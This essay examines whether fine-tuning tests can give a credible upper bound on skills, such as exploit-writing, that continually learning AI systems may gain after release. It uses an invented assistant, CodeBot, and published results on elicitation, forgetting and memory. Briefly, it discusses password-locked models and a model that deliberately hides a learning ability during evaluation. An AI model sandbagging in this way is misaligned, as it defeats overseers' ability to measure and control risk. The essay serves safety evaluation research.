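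In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Twenty-six bytes seems too little to hold the rules of arithmetic, so most of the necessary knowledge must already have been in the model.

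Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on a worked solution makes the model learn many irrelevant details, such as the solution's exact wording, while a right-or-wrong reward provides at most 1 bit per attempt, all of it relevant. An evaluator who trains few parameters to save money may therefore improve the model's performance much more with rewards than with demonstrations.

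In another experiment by Morris and colleagues, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters, a gain of only 3.6 points. Much of the original 15-point gain may therefore have come from details of the prompt or answer format. Scores on harder tests still rose substantially, for example from 64.6% to 74.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems.

Training few parameters can still involve a lot of data. For GSM8K, the model went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, or 90,000 attempts. These studies show that the finished change can be tiny, which supports the idea that the skill was latent, but they don't show that an evaluator could find that change with a handful of examples.

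Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put data, parameters and prompts on a common scale. For a model with weights θ, they define the complexity of a task as

*C*(*T*_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on task *T*.

The program includes everything needed to adapt the model, such as a compressed training set, a small set of new weights or a prompt. On some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Models that had only been pretrained could also perform strongly, but reaching their best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers post-trained the models, much shorter programs reached the same scores.

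This partly explains why researchers disagree about how superficial fine-tuning is. Raghavendra and colleagues emphasise that models keep getting better at reasoning long after they have learned the expected format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a short program can give a good score and a longer one a better score, so program sizes of "a few kilobytes" and "gigabytes" can both be right for different levels of performance.

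No algorithm can compute the true minimum program length in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate it from the shortest program they find, which gives only an upper bound. An evaluator who searches for a short program that unlocks a skill and fails to find one therefore hasn't shown that none exists.

### Reasoning from a thousand examples, or one

In 2025, several results suggested that reasoning, too, might need very little fine-tuning data. The best known from supervised fine-tuning are s1 and LIMO. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite both as evidence that adapting a pretrained model takes remarkably little data compared with pretraining, and Morris and colleagues summarise LIMO as finding that a thousand examples are enough for reasoning. The example counts for s1 and LIMO exclude the pretraining data that made so few examples sufficient.

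Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, produced an only slightly higher score of 75.2%.

The model could nearly solve the problem beforehand. It usually got everything right up to the last step, a cube root, and 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70, the correct value to one decimal place. (The official answer in the dataset, 12.8, is slightly wrong.) The model can hardly have learned much mathematics from the problem.

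The single-example run also involved a lot of training. The model made 1,024 attempts, or episodes, at each step, and its best MATH500 score came after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million episodes. Its score on the training problem levelled off before step 100, but its test scores kept rising slowly for more than a thousand steps. An evaluator who plotted the result only against the number of distinct examples would get a very misleading curve.

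Wang and colleagues then changed the reward to see what the model was learning from. The table shows the best score, in per cent, in each case. AIME is a much harder maths competition.

| Training signal | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| Reward for the official answer, 12.8 | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| Reward for the wrong answer 4 | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| Reward for the absurd answer 929725 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
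| No reward, only encouragement of varied output | 63.4 | 8.8 |

Even without a reward, the model gained 27.4 points on MATH500, about 70% of its gain with the official answer. This is partly because the original model often failed to present a proper answer. On one test problem, it repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave a solution. Wang and colleagues found that correcting the format accounted for much of the improvement, including when they trained on the full set of problems.

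On AIME, though, training without a reward produced only about a fifth of the gain. The competition has just 30 questions, so the exact share is unreliable, but a meaningful reward seems to contribute more on hard problems. A large jump on an easier test can consist mostly of better presentation. If a model's score on a hacking test rose by 27 points after a few examples, the evaluator would need to check whether the model had found more vulnerabilities or had only begun to submit its answers properly.

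Contamination is another possible explanation. The model may have seen the test problems, or close copies, during pretraining, so fine-tuning could bring back remembered answers instead of a general ability to reason. Morris and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why Qwen needed fewer trained parameters than Llama. The one-example results also depend heavily on the model. A general-purpose Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained an average of only 1.5 points across six maths tests after training on the same problem, and only 2.3 points after training on all 1,209.

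AIME 2025 provides a partial check, because it took place after Qwen released its maths models. Training a larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, on the sail problem raised its AIME 2025 score from 6.7% to 10.8%, and training it on all 1,209 problems raised the score to 14.6%. The test has only 30 questions, so these differences could be due to chance, but they are much smaller than the gain on MATH500. The Llama model's small gains don't settle the question of contamination either, since the Qwen models had also received far more legitimate maths training.

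### Does reinforcement learning add new skills?

Many researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to do things it could already do. Morris and colleagues cite evidence for this view, and the sail problem fits it well. A natural test is to let the original model try each problem many times. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

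1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and over a 99% chance in 500. If the original model can solve everything the trained one solves when given enough attempts, training has probably only made its good answers more frequent.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the important distinction is whether training makes reachable behaviour more common or extends the range of behaviour the model can reach, not whether it uses reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Either method can do either. Supervised fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations may teach the model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for departing from the original model may only amplify behaviour it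 could already produce. On this view, an assistant that learns from experts' written corrections could acquire new skills more readily than one that learns only from which suggestions people accept.

Even pure amplification could take a model beyond an evaluator's estimate, because what a model can reach in practice depends on how many times it tries. Suppose a model succeeds at a type of attack once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of seeing one succeed, and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until one does. The pooled coding assistant in the earlier example would have about a dozen successes in its 125,000 relevant episodes a year. That might be too few to learn from among so much noisy feedback, but once successes became more common, learning would speed up.

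### Whether cheap unlocking helps the evaluator

If a dangerous skill is latent and a few examples can unlock it, the evaluator hardly needs to extrapolate, because performance in the test has already reached the skill's maximum. Going from 4 demonstrations to 512 added little in most of the password experiments, so a deployed system that saw many times more of the same material should not gain much either. The tiny parameter counts also suggest that much of the benefit of fine-tuning comes from redirecting abilities the model already has.

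With poor demonstrations, adding more examples also made little difference, but the model was still well below its ceiling. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the curve alone whether a model that has plateaued has reached its ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues knew the true ceiling in their password experiments because they had the password, but nobody has a password for a naturally hidden skill.

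CodeBot, the imaginary assistant, shows how this could go wrong. Suppose its evaluators' 2,000 worked exploits were mediocre, and its success rate stayed at 30% however many of them they used. On the first day after release, security researchers supply 100 much better corrections. If a few good demonstrations are enough, CodeBot could jump to 70% that day, after a twentieth as many examples as the evaluators used. The extrapolation factor would be only 0.05. This would be a sample-efficiency jump, a large gain from very few examples that the earlier curve did not predict. (The scenario combines results from separate runs with poor and good demonstrations. A model already trained on the poor ones might respond less quickly.)

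How likely this is depends on whether users know things that the evaluators don't. For well-understood attacks, a developer can hire experts to write excellent demonstrations, so the favourable reading is reasonable. That reading is weaker for skills at which the model might surpass its human teachers, which Greenblatt and colleagues single out as the case where fine-tuning may be unreliable. Evaluators would then have to rely on rewards and face the problem of rare successes.

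Learning after deployment could also make a skill easier to unlock without supplying any examples of it. Donoway and colleagues describe companion experiments in which first teaching a model a related skill reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. A task that would have required teaching then behaved like one that required only elicitation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly found that post-training shortened the programs needed to reach a given score.

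Months of ordinary debugging might do the same for exploit-writing. The single user's assistant in the earlier example handled only about a dozen tasks a year relevant to hacking, which seemed too few to matter. If the hundredfold reduction applied to examples as well as to information, those dozen tasks could teach it as much as 1,200 would have taught the model the evaluators tested.

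## Is an evaluator's fine-tuning a fair stand-in for learning on the job?

An evaluator's fine-tuning is at best a rough stand-in for learning on the job. Even if an evaluator could fine-tune a model on as many examples as it would learn from in deployment, the score could be higher or lower than what the deployed system would reach. It may well be too high, because evaluators can choose better examples than users supply, and because a system that learns many things in turn tends to forget some of them. It can also be too low, because a deployed system may combine skills that the evaluators tested separately, or learn over months in ways that a fine-tuning run can't reproduce. Researchers have measured forgetting fairly thoroughly in the laboratory, but they have much less evidence about how far a deployed system could exceed its test score.

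### Chosen examples and the system's own stream

Suppose CodeBot's evaluators could match its 18,000 user corrections one for one, making the extrapolation factor 1. Their examples would probably be better than the users' corrections, because each would deal with exploits and come with a correct answer, whereas a user's correction might be about anything and might be wrong. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) draws a similar contrast between a developer, who can curate the training material before release, and a deployed agent, which learns from whatever job somebody gives it. If the quality of the examples were the only difference, the fine-tuning test would usually overstate what CodeBot learns.

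However, a deployed system influences what it learns from. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that users respond to a system's output when choosing what to ask next, and that an agent can choose some of its own inputs, for instance by deciding which tool to run. Both create a feedback loop that a fixed dataset lacks. If CodeBot became good at diagnosing crashes, its users might bring it more crashes. Suppose one task in a thousand was relevant to hacking at release, and that share doubled every two months. After six months it would be eight in a thousand, and an evaluator who had copied the first week's mixture of tasks would have underestimated it by a factor of eight.

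A changing stream of tasks can also keep supplying ones of the right difficulty. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, used GRPO, in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. To save compute, they tried discarding the problems that the model couldn't solve in a few attempts at the start, since these gave it no successes to learn from. Average accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 60.0% when they kept those problems, and they note that some of the discarded problems might have become learnable as the model improved. An evaluator who picks exercises to suit the model at release can likewise leave out problems it could learn from later, while users can bring harder work as the assistant improves.

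In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to imitate even good human demonstrations might therefore do worse than one that found its own way of working. A deployed system that learns from results could find such methods by trial and error, though an evaluator could also find some of them with reinforcement learning.

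Few experiments let a system shape its own stream of experience for long, so it is hard to say how these effects balance. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes test environments in which an agent must learn from situations its own earlier behaviour produced. Even there, some protocols let the agent act autonomously for long stretches but still return it to its starting conditions from time to time, which nobody does for a deployed assistant.

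### One training run or many updates

An evaluator usually trains a model once on a shuffled dataset. A deployed system learns in sequence, and each update can damage what it learned from earlier ones. Lai and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same data, to keep the amount of learning equal. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles images and text on seven question-answering tasks, either all together or one after another. The table gives the final accuracy, in per cent, on three of the tasks and the reported average for all seven.

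| Task | Before training | Supervised, together | Supervised, in sequence | GRPO, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 90.5 | 95.2 | 76.1 | 93.0 |
| Geometry3K (geometry) | 37.7 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 38.4 |
| PathVQA (medical images) | 21.8 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 41.3 |
| Average of seven | 49.5 | 62.9 | 54.0 | 60.0 |

(The seven scores that Lai and colleagues list for training together average 61.5%, not 62.9%, but the difference doesn't affect the comparison.)

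Supervised training in sequence ended about eight points below training together, which seems to favour the evaluator. But an upper bound has to hold at every moment of a deployment, not only at the end. Lai and colleagues measured forgetting as the average of each task's final accuracy minus its best accuracy at any stage, and got −10.4 points. The average of the best accuracies must therefore have been

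54.0 + 10.4 = 64.4%,

which is slightly higher than the average for training together. The model never had all seven peaks at once. Still, an evaluator who had taken the joint result as a ceiling would have found that, on average, the sequentially trained model exceeded it at some point on the way.

The training method mattered as much as the sequence. On PathVQA, reinforcement learning reached only 41.3%, so a supervised test would have set an upper bound well above what a system that learns from rewards achieved. On Geometry3K, supervised training roughly halved the model's original score, to 18.1%, perhaps because it taught the model to answer without working through the problem. GRPO without written reasoning also did badly there, at 23.8%. An evaluator who reported 18.1% as the model's upper bound on geometry would have been wrong even at release, because the model already scored about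 twice that before fine-tuning.

The order of the updates can also change the outcome. In a smaller experiment, Lai and colleagues trained a text-only model on school maths and medical exam questions. With supervised training, the model finished at 71.3% on maths if maths came first and 82.4% if it came second. With GRPO, the two orders gave nearly the same result. Chance can account for some of a difference like this, since two training runs on the same data rarely end up identical. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark that applies successive weight updates to deployed self-driving software, criticises three earlier driving benchmarks for not repeating training with different random seeds, which leaves them unable to separate the effect of order from chance.

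### How far forgetting protects the bound

Several studies agree with Lai and colleagues that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found this across models and tasks. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings and compared them at equal performance on the new task. The supervised models still lost more of their earlier abilities. A common explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, so each update changes the model less than imitating somebody else's answers would.

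Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that explanation. They found that the amount of forgetting depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and on the batch size, the number of examples in each update. When they trained a model to use software tools, a gentler setting scored only 1.03 points lower on the new task than an aggressive one, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's general performance. They also trained a model on chemistry questions and then on tool use. With aggressive settings it forgot much of the chemistry, and with gentler ones it kept it. (Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for supervised training than for reinforcement learning. The two methods' rates aren't directly comparable, but this might account for some of the forgetting they saw.)

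Joshi and colleagues used self-distillation fine-tuning, a 2026 method from Shenfeld and colleagues, as their main comparison. One copy of the model answers a question unaided. At each point in that answer, a second copy, which can also see an expert's answer, predicts the next token. Training moves the first copy's predictions towards the second's. The method was less sensitive to its settings than ordinary supervised training, but a model trained with it could still forget a great deal if the researchers looked only at the new task.

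An evaluator who wants a ceiling can use aggressive fine-tuning settings, because it doesn't matter if the test copy loses unrelated skills. A developer has to keep the product generally useful and would choose gentler settings. The evaluator's figure should therefore slightly overestimate what the deployed model will learn, but in the tool-use experiment the difference would have been only about one point. Developers also have a commercial reason to reduce forgetting, so a safety case that relied on forgetting would weaken as their methods improved.

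Forgetting may not remove the skill. An earlier study listed in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that fine-tuning skews which task a model infers from its input, rather than erasing its abilities. If this is usually true, a forgotten skill is a latent capability, and the password experiments suggest that a few good examples might bring it back.

### Losing the ability to learn

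A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. If this happened to a deployed system, it would gain less than a fresh copy trained on the same amount of data. Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that the problem appeared after long training on changing data and affected smaller networks sooner.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters become slower to learn new material as training continues. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly the copy's loss fell, and discarded the copy. At first, training on the other languages generally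 helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly.

They fitted a power law to when the decline began:

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269,

where *P* is the number of parameters (leaving out those that represent the vocabulary) and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters it gives about 9 trillion, or roughly two and a half years of learning at the 3.5 trillion tokens a year assumed earlier for Composer. Pretraining probably counts towards the total, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw the same decline when they mixed the languages together from the start. The 7-billion figure is a rough guide at best, because that model is 22 times larger than any they trained.

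An evaluator shouldn't count on this decline in learning ability to limit what a deployed system learns. The decline was small enough that differences between languages often hid it. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, coding and general questions in sequence, with 20 passes over each, and found later tasks only mildly harder to learn. The decline may be even smaller in real deployments. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that the abrupt task switches in most experiments are contrived and finds that smoother transitions reduce the decline.

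### Skills that help each other

Evaluators normally fine-tune a model on one dangerous skill and then test that skill. A deployed assistant learns many ordinary skills at once, some of which may help with the dangerous one. Pacchiardi and colleagues list this kind of transfer among the ways continual learning could go wrong, and cite a finding that including code in pretraining improved a model's reasoning in ordinary language.

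Researchers have mostly measured modest transfer under sequential training. After Lai and colleagues trained their model on the seven tasks in sequence with GRPO, its score on MMMU, a broad exam-style benchmark outside those tasks, rose from 52.1% to 54.2%. Supervised training on the same sequence lowered it to 40.1%. In the language experiment, earlier practice improved the measure of learning Vietnamese by a little over 1.5% for the 314-million-parameter model and by 0.5% for the 53-million-parameter model. Larger models may therefore benefit more, which is a reason for caution about frontier systems. Donoway and colleagues reported a much larger effect, but they taught a skill chosen for its relevance.

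An evaluator could account for some transfer by fine-tuning the system first on a broad sample of its expected work and then on the dangerous skill. Testing every combination of ordinary skills would be impractical, since even 20 skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

### Notes and long contexts instead of weights

Many products learn by adding to a context window or a memory store, so an evaluator who fine-tunes a model's weights is testing a different mechanism. The best available measurements suggest that learning through context or memory is still weak. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems sequences of related problems with a hidden structure to discover. In one sequence, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A system that remembers what the names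 mean needs fewer queries for later questions.

To separate learning from ability the model already had, they also ran each system without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without)/(maximum score − score without).

If a system scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain would be 15 of the 60 remaining points, or 25%. The best system across six subjects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad it maintained itself. GPT-5.4 did about as well with Mem0, an automatic memory system, as with its full history, but much worse with a notepad. Systems often held on to early beliefs even after feedback showed those beliefs were wrong.

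These results suggest that the fine-tuning test is cautious for memory-only products. However, the models were not the strongest available by October 2026, and most of the sequences had only tens of problems. Asawa and colleagues did not test systems that update their own weights. They say existing tests of self-adapting models measure things like whether a model has absorbed a supplied text, rather than whether it improves over a series of related jobs.

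Tests of memory features often have a similar gap. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that many benchmarks test a system with questions about a ready-made history, which usually can't show whether it has formed a new capability. The paper also warns that an agent can store its own reflections and later retrieve them as if they were facts. Evaluators could write a synthetic memory as large as a real one, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that they couldn't easily reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up in a real memory over months.

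A memory store can also make a system more dangerous without making it more skilled. Pacchiardi and colleagues separate capabilities from factual knowledge, such as a memorised access key, and from the tools and permissions available to the system. An assistant that has learned where a company keeps its passwords could do more damage than the tested version even if its hacking skill hadn't changed. A fine-tuning test on practice exploits would not detect this added risk.

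### Learning that training may not reach

Clymer's argument at Redwood Research goes further, implying that fine-tuning might not be able to reproduce some learning on the job at all. He imagines a model with a recurrent state, a set of internal numbers that it updates as it works and carries forward, so that it can learn without changing its weights. Developers train the model to learn over periods of days, and this ability might then generalise to learning over a month, though nobody trained it to do that.

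An evaluator who wanted to bring out the month-long ability by fine-tuning would have to train over month-long sequences, which is known to work badly. Training through a recurrent state passes a correction backwards from an error to the earlier steps that contributed to it, and each step multiplies the correction by some factor. If that factor averaged 0.99, only about 0.004% of the correction would remain after 1,000 steps, so training would barely change what the model does at the early steps. If it averaged 1.01, the correction would grow about 21,000-fold and make training unstable. The evaluator could use reinforcement learning instead, but each attempt might take a month to produce one reward.

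If the argument is right, a model could have a learning ability that fine-tuning would neither teach nor reveal. Clymer is mainly worried about a model that deliberately hides such an ability during tests, but an evaluator could also miss it in an honest model by not giving the model a month to learn on the job. He adds that password-style experiments might not help with this kind of ability.

Clymer hedges the argument with "possibly" and "perhaps", and offers no experiment that shows the effect. He also limits his discussion to stationary deployments, in which the model and its environment stay fixed, and suggests that developers repeat their tests as conditions change. In current products, the closest thing to learning on the job is an agent that reads its own notes, and the results from *Continual Learning Bench* suggest that such agents don't yet learn very well. Steven Byrnes, quoted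 in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, doubts that a language model could ever build up whole new fields of knowledge through its context window alone. But a dangerous skill might require much less knowledge than that, so even if he is right, an agent might still learn one in a month.

### Small differences and several end states

An evaluator could avoid some of these problems by letting the system learn as it would in deployment and watching what happens. (Whether such trial deployments can keep a system within a tested range is a separate question.) Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that would remain: the system might be highly sensitive to small differences, and it might have several stable end states.

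Weather is the standard example of sensitivity. Meteorologists know the equations well, but small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference δ₀ grows roughly as

δ(*t*) = δ₀*e*^(λ*t*),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Suppose two copies of CodeBot differed by 0.1 points in hacking skill and the difference doubled every week. It would reach 10 points in under seven weeks. If the evaluator could make the copies a thousand times more alike at the start, that would delay the same result by only ten weeks.

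In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, altered one copy slightly, and trained both on identical data in the same order. Early in a new network's training, changing a single weight was enough to lead the copies to different solutions. Pretrained networks were far more stable, which is encouraging because deployed systems start from pretrained models. However, stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes reduced it. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, so the comparison with weather may be misleading. The copies also saw the same data throughout, whereas two deployed systems that began to behave differently would soon receive different work.

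Sensitivity is a more serious problem for forecasting than for setting an upper bound. Nobody can predict the temperature in London a year from today, but it is safe to say it won't reach 60°C. Similarly, a chaotic learner's path could be unpredictable but never go above some level of skill.

Several stable end states, called attractors in dynamical systems theory, threaten the bound more directly, because one of them might lie above it. A system that starts near one tends to settle there, so observing it doesn't show where the others are. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that stored memories could create several such states, since what a system has saved influences what it retrieves and saves next. Suppose an invented system, CodeBot, starts with one note about web design and one about exploits. In each session it picks a note at random, works on that subject and adds another note of the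 same kind. The share of exploit notes eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. One copy in ten would end up with more than 90% exploit notes, and an evaluator who ran 20 copies would have a 12% chance of seeing no such copy.

Good test runs can't rule out chaos or another end state. An evaluator can demonstrate chaos with one pair of nearly identical copies that diverge exponentially, or another end state with one run that settles somewhere new. But proving that neither exists would require knowing something about every state the system could reach. Even if the test runs were a perfect sample of real use, and 1% of real runs would end badly, 100 test runs would all look safe 37% of the time. At that rate, if 10,000 customers had assistants that learned separately, about 100 of them would have a dangerous assistant. An attacker could also search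 for the rare inputs that make an assistant dangerous.

Pacchiardi and colleagues call the prevalence and severity of both problems "empirical questions" and do not claim that today's systems have either. They think developers can design systems to avoid both problems, but accept that this might be impossible for general-purpose systems.

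## What would make an extrapolated figure a credible upper bound?

An extrapolated figure is a credible upper bound only if the evaluator can defend every step between the fine-tuning test and the harm that might follow, and can say how likely each step is to fail. This seems achievable for an assistant that learns from one ordinary user's work, but it is much harder for a system that pools the work of thousands. Even if 30 past forecasts had all held, the chance that at least one of 20 dangerous skills improves faster than forecast could still be large. Safety margins and records of what other people's models have achieved help a little, but nobody has tested either on a system that keeps learning.

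### Forecasts, intervals and bounds

Suppose CodeBot's evaluators measure a 30% success rate on test vulnerabilities and extrapolate it to 50% after 180 days. The 50% is a point forecast, or single best guess, and even a good one will be too low about half the time. A prediction interval adds a range and a probability, such as a 90% chance that the true rate will be between 38% and 62%. If the other 10% is split evenly between the two ends, there is a 5% chance that the true rate will be above 62%, so the evaluators can give 62% as an upper bound with 95% confidence. They can always gain confidence by raising the bound, but a bound of 100% is useless because no success rate can exceed it.

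Evaluators usually calculate such an interval from one fitted formula, so it accounts for noise in the data but not for the chance that the formula is wrong. A wrong formula can matter far more than noise, as the curve-fitting examples showed.

Suppose the evaluators instead give a separate 95% bound for each month of a year. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 12 bounds held would be 0.95¹², or 54%. Errors for a single system probably tend to go in the same direction, so the real chance should be higher, but still below 95%. The evaluators need to bound the highest score CodeBot reaches at any time in the year.

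### From a test score to a risk

Joshua Clymer's essay for Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a four-step procedure for producing an upper bound. The developer first chooses a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that a model inserts into company code each month. The developer then builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it. Next, the developer elicits the best performance it can on the proxy. Finally, it extrapolates from the result to a bound on the risk metric.

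For CodeBot, the risk metric might be the number of working exploits it helps people produce each month. The proxy is the set of test vulnerabilities, and the elicitation is the fine-tuning on 2,000 worked exploits. Because CodeBot keeps learning, its evaluators have to extrapolate both from 2,000 examples to 18,000 and from test vulnerabilities to real attacks. With a frozen model, they would need only the second extrapolation.

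Clymer's method requires the developer to replace the people or model it is worried about with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous. For instance, a red team of 100 full-time contractors could stand in for lone-wolf terrorists, since it probably has more people than all of them combined and each member is probably more skilled. But Clymer doubts that any developer could find a substitute for the whole machine learning research community, which would keep finding better ways to use an openly released model.

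CodeBot's evaluators fine-tune a copy of it as a substitute. If CodeBot learns from a single user, the comparison is like the one with lone-wolf terrorists, because a professional team can plausibly teach the copy more than one programmer would teach CodeBot. If it pools the work of 10,000 users, it is closer to the research community.

For the copy's extrapolated score to bound the harm, five premises have to hold:

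- The developer knows the deployed learning volume, or at least the most it could be.
- The evaluators' examples teach the model at least as much as the same number of deployed ones.
- The learning curve has no break between the largest amount tested and the deployed volume.
- The tested skills cover the dangerous ones.
- The test score tracks the real harm.

If each of the five premises has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that all five are true, without assuming anything about how the failures are related, has to keep the five chances to a total of 5%, or an average of 1% each.

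### The amount and quality of what the system learns from

The deployed volume should be the easiest of these to establish, since a developer can count what its system learns from. Before release, the developer has to guess, but it can allow for error by reading the curve at, say, ten times the expected volume. Under a power law with β = 0.2, that lowers the predicted excess loss by only a little over a third, so the allowance loosens the bound fairly little, provided the evaluators know the curve.

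Evaluators can make a similar allowance for example quality. If one deployed example teaches the model as much as *r* of their own examples, they should read the curve at *r* times the deployed volume. With *r* = 5, CodeBot's 18,000 corrections count as 90,000 examples, and the extrapolation factor rises from 9 to 45. However, no value of *r* helps if the curve levelled off because the evaluators' demonstrations were poor, as happened in the password experiments.

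According to Clymer, the evaluators' examples should be good because people can spend a week writing or checking an action that an agent would produce in five minutes. But as Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, there are no training examples for a kind of vulnerability that people have not yet identified. A deployed system that learns from automatic tests might discover such a vulnerability by itself.

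### A perfect record of 30 forecasts

Evaluators could back-test the method on harmless skills for which large datasets already exist. They would fit a curve to the results from a small part of each dataset, extrapolate a bound from it, and check whether later gains took the model above that bound.

Suppose they try this on 30 skills and find no breaks. If the true chance of a break is *p* for each skill, and the skills are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that would make this result only 5% likely:

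(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

An evaluator who then extrapolates the curves of 20 dangerous skills has to allow for a chance of at least one break as high as

1 − (1 − 0.095)²⁰ ≈ 86%.

The 86% is an upper limit at that confidence level, not a best estimate. An evaluator who initially treated every value of *p* as equally likely would put the chance at 39% after the 30 successes. Even 39% is far too high for a safety claim. To lower the 86% to 5%, the evaluator would need about 1,170 back-tests with no breaks. If one of the original 30 had shown a break, the limit on *p* would rise to about 15%, and the limit for the 20 dangerous skills to 96%.

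Related skills might break together. If all 20 dangerous skills broke together or not at all, the chance of any break would be the same as for a single skill, at most 9.5%. But the back-tested skills might be related too. If the 30 consisted of ten groups of three, and the skills within each group always behaved alike, they would amount to only ten tests, and the limit on *p* would be 26%.

The back-tests also have to resemble the forecast they support. A record at an extrapolation factor of 10 is weak evidence about breaks at a factor of 12,500, and a record on school maths may be weak evidence about hacking. Breaks don't seem especially rare, because many of the 46 benchmarks that Lourie and colleagues examined failed to follow a regular curve. Nobody can back-test a skill that no model has learned yet.

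A mathematical limit on what the model could ever learn would avoid the need for a long record. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims to prove one, arguing that fine-tuning can rearrange a model's computation but can't increase the amount, so extra data wouldn't move the limit. The proof allows unlimited training resources but assumes a fixed architecture. Even if the theorem is right, it would be difficult to apply to CodeBot, because an agent that can run programs and save notes does some of its computing outside the model. Somebody would also have to show that a dangerous attack lies beyond the limit.

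### Untested skills and real attacks

Evaluators can extrapolate only the skills they thought to test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that AI systems learn from a much wider range of material than any person does, so the systems may become capable in unexpected ways. For example, a language model also trained on genomic data might notice biological threats that human experts miss. Barnett and Thiergart add that if a system can learn new capabilities by itself, people should stop thinking of its capabilities as fixed. This is a serious problem for a list of 20 dangerous skills drawn up before release, which may omit skills the system learns later.

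A dangerous task can also combine skills that each look safe. Barnett and Thiergart describe a system that narrowly fails every component of a task and then reaches the necessary level by learning in context. If an attack has five independent steps and CodeBot succeeds at each one half the time, it completes the whole attack 3% of the time. If its success rate on each step rises to 80%, it completes the attack 33% of the time. This tenfold increase could happen even if the curve for each step were smooth. Evaluators should therefore combine the bounds for the individual steps, or test the whole attack, instead of checking each step against its own danger level.

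The evidence is mixed on whether test scores overstate or understate real ability. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated the model's benchmark results as a rough upper limit on its real-world ability. Earlier agents had solved difficult hour-long coding problems in METR's tests but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Barnett and Thiergart give an older example of a test that understated ability. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common type of memory error) in one benchmark. With better supporting software, from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

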